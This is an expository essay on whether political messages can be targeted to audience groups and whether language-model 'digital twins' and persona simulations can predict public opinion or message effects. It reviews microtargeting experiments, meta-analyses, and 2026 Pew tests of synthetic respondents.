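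This contradicts the common belief that people who dislike an argument will harden their views against it. If persuasion is usually parallel, a campaign can broadcast its messages fairly safely, whereas frequent backlash would require it to keep them away from opponents.

However, the best message can differ between groups even when persuasion is roughly parallel. In an invented example, message A moves liberals by 3.2 points and conservatives by 2.9, while message B moves them by 3.0 and 3.1. The two groups respond similarly to each message, but A is better for liberals and B for conservatives. If the groups are equal in size, sending either message to everyone moves people by an average of 3.05 points, and sending each group its better message raises the average to 3.15. Parallel persuasion therefore limits how much a campaign can gain by matching messages to groups, but doesn't rule out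 a gain.

### The sample that an interaction requires

Such small differences between groups are very hard to detect. Suppose an experiment has N people, half of whom receive a message, and that their answers have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect is then 2σ/√N. If the researcher divides the same people into two equal categories, each has only N/2 people, so the standard error of the effect within a category is √2 times larger. Subtracting one category's effect from the other's combines two such errors and multiplies the standard error by √2 again:

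standard error of the interaction = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. An interaction as large as the average effect therefore needs four times the sample. An interaction half as large needs sixteen times the sample, because the researcher has to halve the standard error twice.

The table applies this to a message that raises support by two percentage points on average. It assumes that opinion is about evenly split and that the researcher wants an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

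| What the researcher wants to detect | Effects in the two categories | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect of 2 points | Any | 19,600 |
| An interaction of 2 points | 3 and 1 | 78,400 |
| An interaction of 1 point | 2.5 and 1.5 | 313,600 |

A researcher who looked for the one-point interaction with only 19,600 people would have about an 11 percent chance of a significant result, and a significant estimate would have to be at least 2.8 times the true size. If journals publish mainly significant findings, readers will see a few exaggerated interactions and few of the nonsignificant ones. Coppock and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments. If only the significant ones had been published, readers would have seen one large positive effect and three negative ones, and theorists might have tried to explain what was special about those advertisements or weeks.

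The same arithmetic applies when a researcher compares two messages instead of comparing one message with none. If A beats B by one point on average across two equal categories, B can be better in one of them only if A's lead differs by more than two points between the categories. A difference that large is no harder to detect than the average lead. But leads are often small. In the 2020 contests in the archive of campaign tests, two typical advertisements differed by only about 0.4 points, and reliably detecting even a half-point lead would take more than 300,000 people.

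### A gain from targeting

In a two-round experiment, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023, *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*) nevertheless found that advertisements that a statistical model matched to people's characteristics were about 70 percent more persuasive than the best single advertisement. If the best single advertisement moved opinion by two points, the matched ones would move it by about 3.4.

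But most of the advantage came from one of the two policies. A further study used the model to choose which policy to raise with each person, instead of which advertisement to use for a given policy, and the benefit was smaller.

Matching messages to people on several characteristics worked no better than matching on one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they hadn't found much evidence that microtargeting works. This is consistent with the 70 percent gain, because he was talking about the popular idea that a campaign with detailed profiles can find what will sway each person. Dividing people by one characteristic is far cruder, and campaigns could do this long before they had social media data.

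The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use broad audience categories. But the researchers tested the actual advertisements first and then used a model to find the pattern, rather than predicting from a category what its members would like. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the same pattern would hold for the next set of advertisements.

Jacobs-Harukawa used a similar method to target five advertisements against Joe Biden and found no average benefit over choosing the advertisements at random. The exception was a group of 586 people who identified with neither party and had not yet voted. Targeting increased their dislike of Biden by 8.7 percentage points and reduced their intention to vote for him by 7.1 points.

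Jacobs-Harukawa anticipated the objection that a random choice is easy to beat, and attributed 98 percent of the effect in this group to matching advertisements to people better, not to showing the strongest advertisements more often. The experiment's design still favoured targeting, because the advertisements were clearly aimed at different audiences and none seemed likely to beat all the others. Only two of nine comparisons were statistically significant, and both concerned the same people's opinion of the same candidate. The targeted group also took the survey after the untargeted group, so the two were not random halves of the same sample.

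### Messages written for one reader

A campaign with a language model can write a new message for each reader instead of picking one from a short list. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested such messages with GPT-4 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. The model received up to nine facts about a person, such as age, education and party, and wrote a message of about 200 words. Other people received a message tailored to the wrong traits, or one written without any information about the reader. The table gives the effect of each kind of message in percentage points, compared with a control group.

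| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the general ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Each extra fact about the reader added an estimated 0.13 points, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

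In the NATO results, tailoring to the right traits beat tailoring to the wrong ones by almost five points, but the general message did better than either. A researcher who had tested only the two tailored versions would have reported a great success for personalisation.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 misjudged what people with particular traits believe, or wrote to a stereotype of them. The experiment tests the model's knowledge of its readers as much as it tests tailoring. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with two critics that their result doesn't rule out effective personalised persuasion by AI. They expect that other methods or stronger models may succeed.

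A newer test points the same way as the original. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) describes two preregistered experiments in which messages from a language model generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Customised messages were not demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic one. (Personalisation during a conversation with a model is a separate question.)

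### Matching a message to a motive

Psychologists who match messages to people's goals, values or personality report much larger benefits. In a typical example, an appeal for volunteers tells people who want to make contacts that volunteering helps them network, and tells people who want to help others that it benefits society. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments with 206,482 participants in total. Matched messages outperformed comparison messages, with an average effect of r = 0.20, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

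That figure is very large compared with the results for political advertising. If we assume that ratings of the candidates in 2016 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a presidential advertisement moved them by about 0.03 standard deviations. The added benefit of matching in the psychologists' experiments would then be about twelve times the entire effect of the advertisement.

Matching effects also vary widely around the average. The reviewers estimate that about one in ten would be −0.20 or lower, meaning that the matched message does noticeably worse than the alternative.

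Selective publication could have inflated the average. The reviewers compared journal articles with unpublished dissertations and found no overall difference. They also ran 152 statistical checks for various kinds of bias. Of these, 18 suggested that the effects were overestimated and 14 that they were underestimated. The reviewers concluded that publication bias had probably not affected their findings much.

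In the review's plots, a large share of the reported interactions between type of person and type of message fell just inside the conventional limit for statistical significance. That pattern can arise when researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. These interactions matter most for audience categories, so the average of 0.20 deserves less confidence here than the size of the review would suggest.

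### Compared with what?

Even if the average is accurate, much of the apparent conflict between the psychologists and the political scientists comes from their choice of comparison message. In the review, the advantage of matching was 0.30 over messages that conflicted with a person's motives, but only 0.17 over generic ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) compared AI-written liberal messages with conservative ones. For each standard deviation more liberal people were, they would give about $2 more in every $100 to a politician who used the liberal messages instead of the conservative ones. That is good evidence against sending liberals a conservative appeal, but little evidence on whether a liberal appeal would beat a neutral one.

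Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, measured the effect of matching a message to people's politics separately from the effect of mismatching it. They showed 1,101 Americans an advertisement for a fictional organisation that worked to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. One version appealed to liberal values, one to conservative values and one to neither. Compared with the neutral version, the conservative one lowered moderate liberals' opinion of the organisation by 1.05 standard deviations, while the liberal one raised it by only 0.07. For most of the political spectrum, the neutral version did at least as well as the matched one. Only people with strong political views clearly preferred an appeal to their own side.

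In this experiment, nearly all the benefit of matching advertisements to people's politics came from not showing them the other side's advertisement. The researchers recruited people evenly across the political scale, and their fitted results imply that showing everyone their own side's advertisement instead of the other side's would improve opinion by about 0.67 standard deviations on average. Showing each person whichever of the three advertisements suited them best would improve it by only about 0.06 standard deviations over showing everyone the neutral one.

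The researchers designed these openly partisan advertisements to provoke a conflict, so milder appeals would probably do less damage when they reached the wrong people. The organisation was also fictional, so participants who read that it served conservative goals were learning one of the few facts available about it. Voters in 2016 already knew a lot about Clinton and Trump, so they could learn much less from one more advertisement.

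The choice of traits also explains some of the disagreement. Psychologists usually pick a motive that should matter for a particular message and write two versions that differ mainly in whether they appeal to it. Campaigns are more likely to have broad categories, such as party or age, and advertisements that mix several appeals. In the 2022 review, the advantage was 0.22 when experimenters created the motive, for instance by having people think about safety before they read the message. It was 0.17 when they measured an existing trait and 0.14 when they inferred it, as campaigns usually do, from something else such as nationality.

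A generic message in a psychology experiment may also be much easier to beat than a message that won a pretest. Stafford notes that in a study of personality-tailored political advertisements, the differences between advertisements were far larger than the benefit of personalising them. If one advertisement beats another by five points overall and matching an advertisement to personality adds one point, the stronger advertisement is the right choice for both personality types.

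The contrast between laboratory and field explains less than it might seem to. Nearly two-thirds of the experiments in the review used students. The political researchers recruited a wider public, but Coppock, Tappin and their colleagues still studied people who had agreed to watch an advertisement in a survey. In a real campaign, errors like those in purchased audiences would reduce even the gain that Tappin and colleagues found.

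## Can a language model reproduce a population's attitudes?

An analyst who cannot reach an audience could instead question a language model instructed to answer as its members would. If the model gets people's existing attitudes wrong, it is unlikely to predict how a message will change them, so researchers first need to compare its answers with those of real people asked the same questions.

Researchers simulate audiences in two main ways. The more common is to give a general-purpose model a persona prompt, in which they describe a person and ask the model to answer as that person. The other is to train a model on what a population reads and hears, then use the opinions in its output to forecast the population's opinions.

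### Training a model on the news

Wartime analysts studied enemy newspapers and radio partly to work out what the audience believed. In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023), Eric Chu and colleagues tried to automate this inference. They further trained copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on online news, television broadcasts or radio programmes. Each copy represented people with a particular "media diet".

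BERT fills in missing words. A researcher can use it to estimate an audience's attitudes by entering a sentence such as "Closing shops to slow the virus is ___" and comparing the probabilities of "necessary" and "unnecessary". If "necessary" is more likely in a copy of BERT trained on one channel than in a copy trained on another, the researcher predicts that the first channel's audience will be more in favour of closing shops.

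Eric Chu's team gave the language model BERT extra training on media diets, then compared its predictions with nationally representative American surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. For COVID-19, the predictions had a correlation of 0.458 with people's answers, compared with 0.274 without the extra training. The training raised the share of variation the model explained from about 8 percent to 21 percent. For consumer confidence, the correlation was only 0.104, or about 1 percent of the variation. One plausible reason for the difference is that most people learned about the virus from the news but could judge the economy from their own wages and shopping bills.

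The audiences of different channels also differ in age, education and other characteristics, so a model's predictions might seem to reflect the influence of the news when they only reflect who is watching. The researchers used demographic controls to address this, and reworded their prompts to check that the result didn't depend on one phrasing. They did not claim that the media caused the opinions. People often choose outlets that already agree with them. This matters little for forecasting baseline attitudes, but it matters a lot to anyone who hopes to change opinions by changing the broadcasts.

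This was a direct test of forecasting attitudes from documents and broadcasts, and the COVID-19 result is moderately encouraging. But the United States is a fairly easy place to try it, because Americans choose among many outlets and surveys record their choices. Where everybody hears the same state radio, the method would give the same forecast for loyal, wavering and disaffected listeners. It would also learn what the government broadcasts, which listeners may not believe. General-purpose models may have a milder version of this problem, since *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues) finds that government control of the media affects them too.

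Some later researchers have trained models on survey answers instead of the news. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues assembled 3,362 survey questions for this purpose in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, because persona prompts had struggled to predict the distribution of answers. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) describes the training as adjusting the model until the probabilities it assigns to answers A, B and C match the shares of people who chose them. This is a sensible way to correct the model's errors, but it requires surveys of similar people. An analyst studying an enemy population may have none, which is when a model trained on broadcasts would be most useful.

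Other research has moved from measuring opinion to forecasting how it changes. In a doctoral thesis, *Language Models as Opinion Models*, Brannon (2025) developed tools to forecast persuasion.

### Describing a person to the model

Lisa Argyle and colleagues made persona prompting well known in 2023. They gave GPT-3 short backstories based on the demographic traits of real American survey respondents, and found that its answers reproduced many of the patterns in the respondents' own. They called the result a "silicon sample". The approach resembles the Simulmatics electorate of 1960, except that GPT-3 generated the answers.

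Critics soon ran a similar test on ChatGPT 3.5, asking it to adopt personas and rate how they felt about social and political groups. The averages looked plausible, but the ratings varied too little from one persona to the next. They also changed when the researchers slightly reworded the prompt or repeated the same prompt a few months later. *AI-generated survey data*, a guide for researchers, recommends base models, which companies have not yet trained to be helpful assistants, because they represent the American population better. It also warns against using closed commercial models in research that others need to reproduce, because undisclosed updates can change the results substantially.

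Those early models were much weaker than current ones, and a few demographic facts describe a person poorly. Joon Sung Park and colleagues supplied far more information by interviewing more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each. They used each transcript to build an agent that simulated that person. The agents matched people's survey answers about 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

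Comparing the agents with people's own consistency is reasonable because people don't always repeat their answers, but the ratio makes the agents look more accurate than they are. Suppose people repeat their own answers 80 percent of the time. A ratio of 0.85 would then mean that the agents match 0.85 × 80 = 68 percent of answers and get nearly a third wrong. If always guessing the most popular answer were right 55 percent of the time, guessing would score 55/80, or about 69 percent, on the same measure without any interview. The agents would have closed only (68 − 55) / (80 − 55), or about half, of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency.

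The ratio also doesn't show whether the errors cancel out. The simulated level of support for a policy will be accurate if as many agents wrongly support it as wrongly oppose it, but it could be far off if most of the errors go the same way. Two-hour interviews are also expensive, and a campaign that can interview 1,000 members of its audience could ask them its questions directly. The agents would be more useful later, when the campaign thinks of new questions and can't go back to the same people.

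### Digital twins and a general benchmark

Companies now offer "digital twins", simulated versions of particular people built from data about them. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns ran four experiments on popular ways of making them. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people planned to support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. A model trained on many published polls could get the familiar questions right without simulating anybody, so the less familiar questions are the better test.

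More data and bigger models did not help in those experiments. *Synthetic Sampling Report II* similarly found that upgrading to GPT-5 and adding information about turnout and attitudes did not reliably improve accuracy, and sometimes reduced it. One result on immigration attitudes was off by 11.3 points. Verasight, which published both reports, sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations do badly.

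Election results can be used to check synthetic data without relying on surveys. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points in a typical race, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. The comparison covered only 14 races, so much of that difference could be due to chance. Still, in a race that already has a polling average, the simulation would have to beat that average to add anything.

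SimBench, a broader benchmark for simulated audiences, combines 20 datasets and compares the distribution of a model's answers with that of a human group. A score of 0 means the model does no better than assuming every answer is equally popular, and 100 means a perfect match. Jung and An report that the best models in the SimBench evaluation scored 40.80. This is clearly above 0, but 0 is a low standard because an analyst with even an old survey would rarely assume that all answers are equally popular.

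### Pew's digital twins

The most detailed recent test of digital twins is Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). Pew surveys a panel of randomly selected American adults. It repeated three of these surveys, from January, March and April 2026, on simulated panelists and compared the answers to nearly 300 questions.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes one digital twin for each real panelist, with 6,700 twins for the January survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April. Each twin's profile listed the person's age, education, race, income, county, religious attendance, ideology and party, and whether and how they had voted in 2022 and 2024. The researchers added 71 of the person's answers to an earlier survey, on subjects such as trust in other people and cuts to Social Security. They also had GPT-5.1 write an "expert reflection" on what each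 profile might imply about the person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the questionnaire for each twin, one question at a time, with its previous answers kept in the prompt.

The simulation had far more information about each person than a propagandist or advertiser usually would, yet its estimates differed from the human results by an average of 12 percentage points. The difference exceeded 15 points on about 28 percent of questions. The table gives the average error in points for each survey and group.

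| Group | Average | January | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 | 11.3 | 14.7 | 11.2 |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 16.1 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| Black | 15.1 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 12.7 |
| Hispanic | 13.9 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 12.3 |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 13.6 | 12.2 | 16.7 | 11.9 |
| Asian | 13.5 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 11.9 |
| White | 12.5 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 11.6 |

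Errors were largest for Republicans and Black adults. Sampling noise in the human surveys probably explains some of the difference between groups, because estimates for smaller groups are noisier. But Republicans are not a small group, so noise can't explain the simulation's large errors for them.

The twins also overstated the public's knowledge and certainty. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), 98 percent of the twins correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52 percent of adults. On opinion questions that offered "not sure," people chose it 16 percent of the time and the twins 4 percent, even though the twins had been told that not knowing some things was realistic. A planner relying on the twins would expect the audience to understand references that nearly half of it would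 miss.

Pew's work depends on human surveys, so it has an interest in this result too, but it described its method in detail and gave the simulation a good chance of succeeding. It used the January survey to choose the configuration, which should have favoured the twins on that survey. However, an error below 12 points is possible. Pew acknowledges that asking a model directly for a group's overall percentages is generally more accurate than adding up individual twins. It used twins to see where the errors came from.

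### Too much agreement

The twins agreed with one another much more often than the human panelists did. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that on 47 percent of questions, at least one answer attracted no twins, which never happened among the panelists. Ninety-eight percent of the twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42 percent of adults. When asked about trouble falling asleep, 77 percent of the twins answered "some days", compared with 36 percent of people, and none reported trouble every day.

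A model can overstate agreement within a group by making good guesses about individuals. In Pew's survey, 58 percent of Republicans had a favourable view of Israel. If an analyst knew only that someone was a Republican, the guess most likely to be right would be "favourable". But if a model makes that guess for every Republican, simulated support will be 100 percent. Pew's figure for the simulated Republicans was 95 percent, even though their profiles differed in many ways and the design allowed similar simulated respondents to answer differently.

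This error is serious for anyone who sorts audiences into categories. If we count each person as either favourable or not, two Republicans picked at random would disagree about Israel 49 percent of the time in reality but only about 10 percent in the simulation. A planner who relied on the simulation would think that knowing a person's party was almost enough to predict their view of Israel.

Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, report that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Some of the results are close to stereotypes. Among the Hispanic twins, 97 percent were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43 percent of Hispanic adults. Among the Democratic twins, 86 percent considered billionaires bad for the country, compared with 45 percent of Democrats.

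The tendency has exceptions, so an analyst can't correct for it by shrinking every difference. In one exception, 67 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats found it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces at work, a gap of 56 points. Among the twins, the figures were 35 and 1 percent, a gap of only 34 points.

Commercial work with personas can produce similarly neat groups. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had 200 simulated members of each of four medical specialisms review the same patient record. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship), the link between a persona's specialism and what it put first was 0.93 with the persona descriptions and 0.06 without them, so the descriptions produced nearly all of the difference between specialisms. Real pharmacists probably pay more attention to drug interactions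 than pathologists do, but it would be surprising if their profession determined their priorities so completely. Zhu and colleagues sensibly present their findings as ideas to test on people, not as validated predictions.

Models may contain more information about groups than appears in their answers. Jung and An cite research in which simple statistical methods recovered group opinions from a model's internal states that were absent from its answers. If this works widely, better ways of extracting opinions could reduce the error without a larger model or a longer profile.

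### The choice of model

Results that depend on the wording of a prompt are a problem because there is rarely one obviously correct wording. The choice of model raises the same problem. Pew Research Center repeated most of its January survey with GPT-5.1, and its report *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) gives an average error of 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Opus 4.6. The two simulated publics were very different even though these averages are fairly close.

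| Opinion | People | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale and Opus 4.6 the middle. Neither was consistently better on any subject, so an analyst without a human survey would not know which to trust on a particular question. Even the close match on abortion is partly misleading, because eleven percent of adults wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases, but none of the Opus 4.6 twins did.

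Averaging the two models would not reliably correct their errors, even though those errors often go in opposite directions. The average would work well for the Trump voters in the table, but it would overstate dissatisfaction with the country by 16 points. Morris and colleagues also tried combining models, but this did not fix the problems with their twins.

### Missing the news

Simulated audiences are also less accurate on recent events, because a model's training data stop at some date. In Pew's simulation, 3 percent of the twins had heard a lot about data centres and 94 percent had heard a little. Among real adults, 25 percent had heard a lot and 26 percent had heard nothing at all. After the war between the United States, Israel and Iran began in February 2026, 48 percent of the twins approved of the American strikes, compared with 36 percent of adults. The simulation matched Democrats'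 approval exactly, at 9 percent, but put Republicans' approval at 93 percent when it was 67 percent.

Approval of President Trump shows the problem most clearly, because Pew Research Center asked about it in two of the surveys. In January, 37 percent of adults approved of his performance, and in April, 34 percent did, while the simulated figure was 46 percent both times. Approval among the Democrats' twins was within three points of the survey result. But Republican approval had fallen to 72 percent and then to 69, while approval among the Republican twins stayed at 88. The model had each person's 2024 vote, but it could not infer from this that some of them had since become disappointed.

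Old training data cannot explain all of the errors. Pew had asked more than 120 of the questions before, and the average error on these was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed since.

An analyst could have predicted approval more accurately without a language model by assuming that it had not changed since Pew's previous survey. Pew's October 2025 figure of 40 percent was three points off the January result, which was in turn three points off the April result. The twins were off by nine points in January and twelve in April. This method requires a recent survey, but where nobody has conducted one, an analyst also cannot check the simulation.

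## Can simulated audiences predict which message will work?

A simulated audience can misjudge what people think and still correctly predict which message will persuade them. Suppose 37 percent of people approve of a president, and an advertisement raises the figure to 40 percent. A simulation that estimates 46 and 49 percent is nine points too high both times, but it still gets the three-point increase right because the errors cancel out. The failures of digital twins on opinion polls therefore don't settle whether a campaign can use a language model to choose between messages.

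Success also depends on what the model has to predict. Someone who says he will buy a toothpaste may not buy it. Someone who clicks on a headline may disagree with the article, and someone the article persuades may return to his old view a month later. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that agreement with survey answers cannot show whether a simulation predicts behaviour, which is what practitioners usually want to know.

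### Forecasting survey experiments

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) uses 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, the researchers gave GPT-4 each study's design and answer scales, and profiles of fictional participants listing age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology. GPT-4 then answered as each of them. The researchers forecast each effect by comparing the simulated answers of participants who had received different messages or treatments.

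The forecasts were strongly correlated with the measured effects and about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. GPT-4 might have seen some of the published results during training, so the team separately checked studies it could not have seen. In the earlier version, the correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the accuracy. Well-known models that anyone can download also made accurate forecasts.

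GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to taz, which adds that human forecasters also overestimated them. A consistent overestimate like this doesn't change which message ranks first, and a campaign could correct for it by halving every forecast. Without that correction, the campaign could easily pay for advertising that wasn't worth its cost. Jung and An cite a review of more than 100 simulation studies that similarly found that models often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size.

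A correlation of 0.85 does not mean that GPT-4 can usually pick the better of two advertisements. The effects come from experiments on many subjects, and some treatments are much stronger than others. In an invented example, messages A and B move opinion on one subject by 10 and 11 points, while C and D move opinion on another by 1 and 2 points. A model forecasts 22 and 20 points for the first pair, and 4 and 2 for the second. Its forecasts have a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, but they rank the weaker message first in both pairs.

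Ashokkumar and colleagues also ran a test closer to the choice a campaign faces, using 15 megastudies (large trials that compare many treatments) with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower here, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. That is a modest standard, because experts have failed to identify the best treatment in several trials of this kind.

Results from single experiments can look much better. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Given the gap between the two models, any of these figures may change as models do.

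Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, so they are a more demanding test. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, correctly predicted about 78 percent of the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics, but did less well on subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The 78 percent needs a benchmark, because if most published experiments report that the treatment worked, a forecaster who always predicts success will also be right most of the time.

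Training on past experiments can improve forecasts. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies excluded from training, their strongest model's predictions were 36 percent closer to the spread of people's answers. But a model can match the spread of answers well and still rank messages incorrectly.

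### Forecasting differences between groups

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues also assessed how accurate their forecasts were within demographic subgroups. High accuracy in every subgroup doesn't by itself show that a model can predict which message suits which group. If messages persuade different groups by roughly the same amount, a model that forecasts the same effects for everybody will do well among both Democrats and Republicans. To find out whether a model can help a campaign target its messages, researchers have to score its forecasts of the *difference* in effects between groups.

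Cui and colleagues come closer to testing this in *Can AI replace human subjects?*, which repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of 618 main effects, but only 47 percent of 138 interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Most of the simulated effects were also too large, and only 19 percent of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect.

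The low figure for interactions is discouraging for anyone who wants to match messages to audience categories, but GPT-4's errors explain only part of it. Interactions need much larger samples than main effects, so some of the original findings were probably wrong, and even a perfect simulation would not have reproduced those. The interactions also may not involve audience categories, because the second factor in a psychology experiment can be another feature of the situation rather than a type of person.

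GPT-4's misses could come from overlooking real differences in how groups respond to messages or from predicting differences that don't exist. A campaign would want to know which, because the first error leads to recommending one message for everybody, which is often reasonable anyway, while the second leads to recommending different messages for groups that respond alike. The second error seems a serious risk, since Pew Research Center found that its simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups.

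### Health posters and personality

*PHORECAST* (Qadri, Nhu and colleagues, 2025) used personality to predict how people would rate health posters. The researchers surveyed 1,095 Americans, each of whom saw five of 37 posters on subjects such as smoking, vaccination and nutrition. Before seeing the posters, participants took a 60-question personality test and rated their concern, motivation and other attitudes towards each subject on a nine-point scale. Afterwards, they gave similar ratings and reported emotions such as fear and hope.

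The researchers trained a model called Llama 11B on some of these responses, then tested it with one kind of information about each person at a time. With demographic facts, its predictions came within two points of the person's rating 74.9 percent of the time. That figure was 77.7 percent with personality and how much control people felt they had over their lives, and 80.1 percent with people's opinions on the subject before they saw the poster.

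Personality added almost three percentage points compared with demographics. But the test was lenient, because a guess of 5 on a nine-point scale counted as correct for any answer from 3 to 7. In one of the team's evaluations, a random baseline scored about 66 percent.

The model predicted responses about as well without the poster as with it. When it had a person's demographics, personality and sense of control, it came within two points 78.1 percent of the time with the poster and 81.9 percent without it. The poster increased exact matches by less than one percentage point. So the model was mostly predicting how worried or motivated this sort of person tends to be about a topic such as smoking, and that baseline would be much the same whichever poster the person saw.

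Qadri and colleagues recorded attitudes before and after the posters and assigned the posters at random, so their data could be used to test whether a model predicts which poster changes each type of person's attitudes more. That would be more useful than the accuracy figures, which measure how well the model predicts an individual's rating.

### What people say they will buy

Companies use surveys to decide which products to develop, usually by asking people to rate how likely they are to buy each one on a five-point scale. Language models answer these surveys badly when asked for a number, because their ratings cluster too narrowly or lean toward one end of the scale.

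*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem. The model first writes a sentence about whether it would buy the product, such as "I might try it if it weren't too expensive". A second program turns the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares this list with the lists for prepared statements that match the points on the scale, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The invented example here would probably be closest to the statements in the middle, so the simulated consumer's rating would be about 3.

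The researchers tested the method on 57 surveys by a leading personal-care company, each with 150 to 400 participants. The simulated consumers closely reproduced the spread of the ratings and the ranking of the products. The method could save money for a company that already relies on such surveys to shorten a long list of ideas.

However, the simulation predicts what people say they will buy. If stated intentions predict sales poorly, even a perfect simulation of them will too. Stated intentions did poorly in the Advertising Research Foundation's tests, though those tests compared advertisements for the same brand, not new products. Jung and An cite a study in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who decided not to buy. Overly agreeable simulations would also be a problem in safety tests that use them as targets for persuasion.

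A match for the whole panel also wouldn't show that the model can predict what each category of consumer wants. If it overestimated young people's interest in a product and underestimated older people's, the errors could cancel out in the average.

### Ten personas against one generic reader

People don't always do what they say they would, but publishers that want clicks can measure them directly. The news site Upworthy tested several headlines for the same article by showing them to different readers at random and counting how many clicked. Its records from 2013 to 2015 are public, so researchers can check whether a simulated audience picks the winning headline.

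In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano (2026) used them to test whether personas help. He described ten readers to the model, loosely based on the demographics of American social media users at the time. The model scored each headline three times as each persona, from 0 (no intention of clicking) to 1 (a certain click), and he averaged the 30 scores. For comparison, it also scored each headline 30 times as a generic reader with no profile. The table gives results for 188 tests. The "share of possible gain" is 0 percent if the model always picks the worst headline and 100 percent if it always picks the best.

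| Model and measure | Ten personas | Generic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: picked the winner | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: share of possible gain | 46% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1: picked the winner | 42.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1: share of possible gain | 47% | 65% |

Adding demographic categories lowered performance by 15.7 percentage points in one model and 19.7 in the other. In a larger set of 399 tests, the personas were not much better than random guessing, which would have picked the winner about 30 percent of the time.

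This is surprising because the audience's average response is the average of its categories' responses, so a model that could accurately predict each category's response should lose nothing by considering the categories separately. The result suggests that the profiles added more error than information. The model may have relied on stereotypes of the readers, but Maiorano's experiment can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as role-play itself making the judgements worse. In the larger set, he also tried six ways of combining Gemini's persona scores, including the median and a vote between pairs of headlines. None ranked the headlines as well as the generic reader did.

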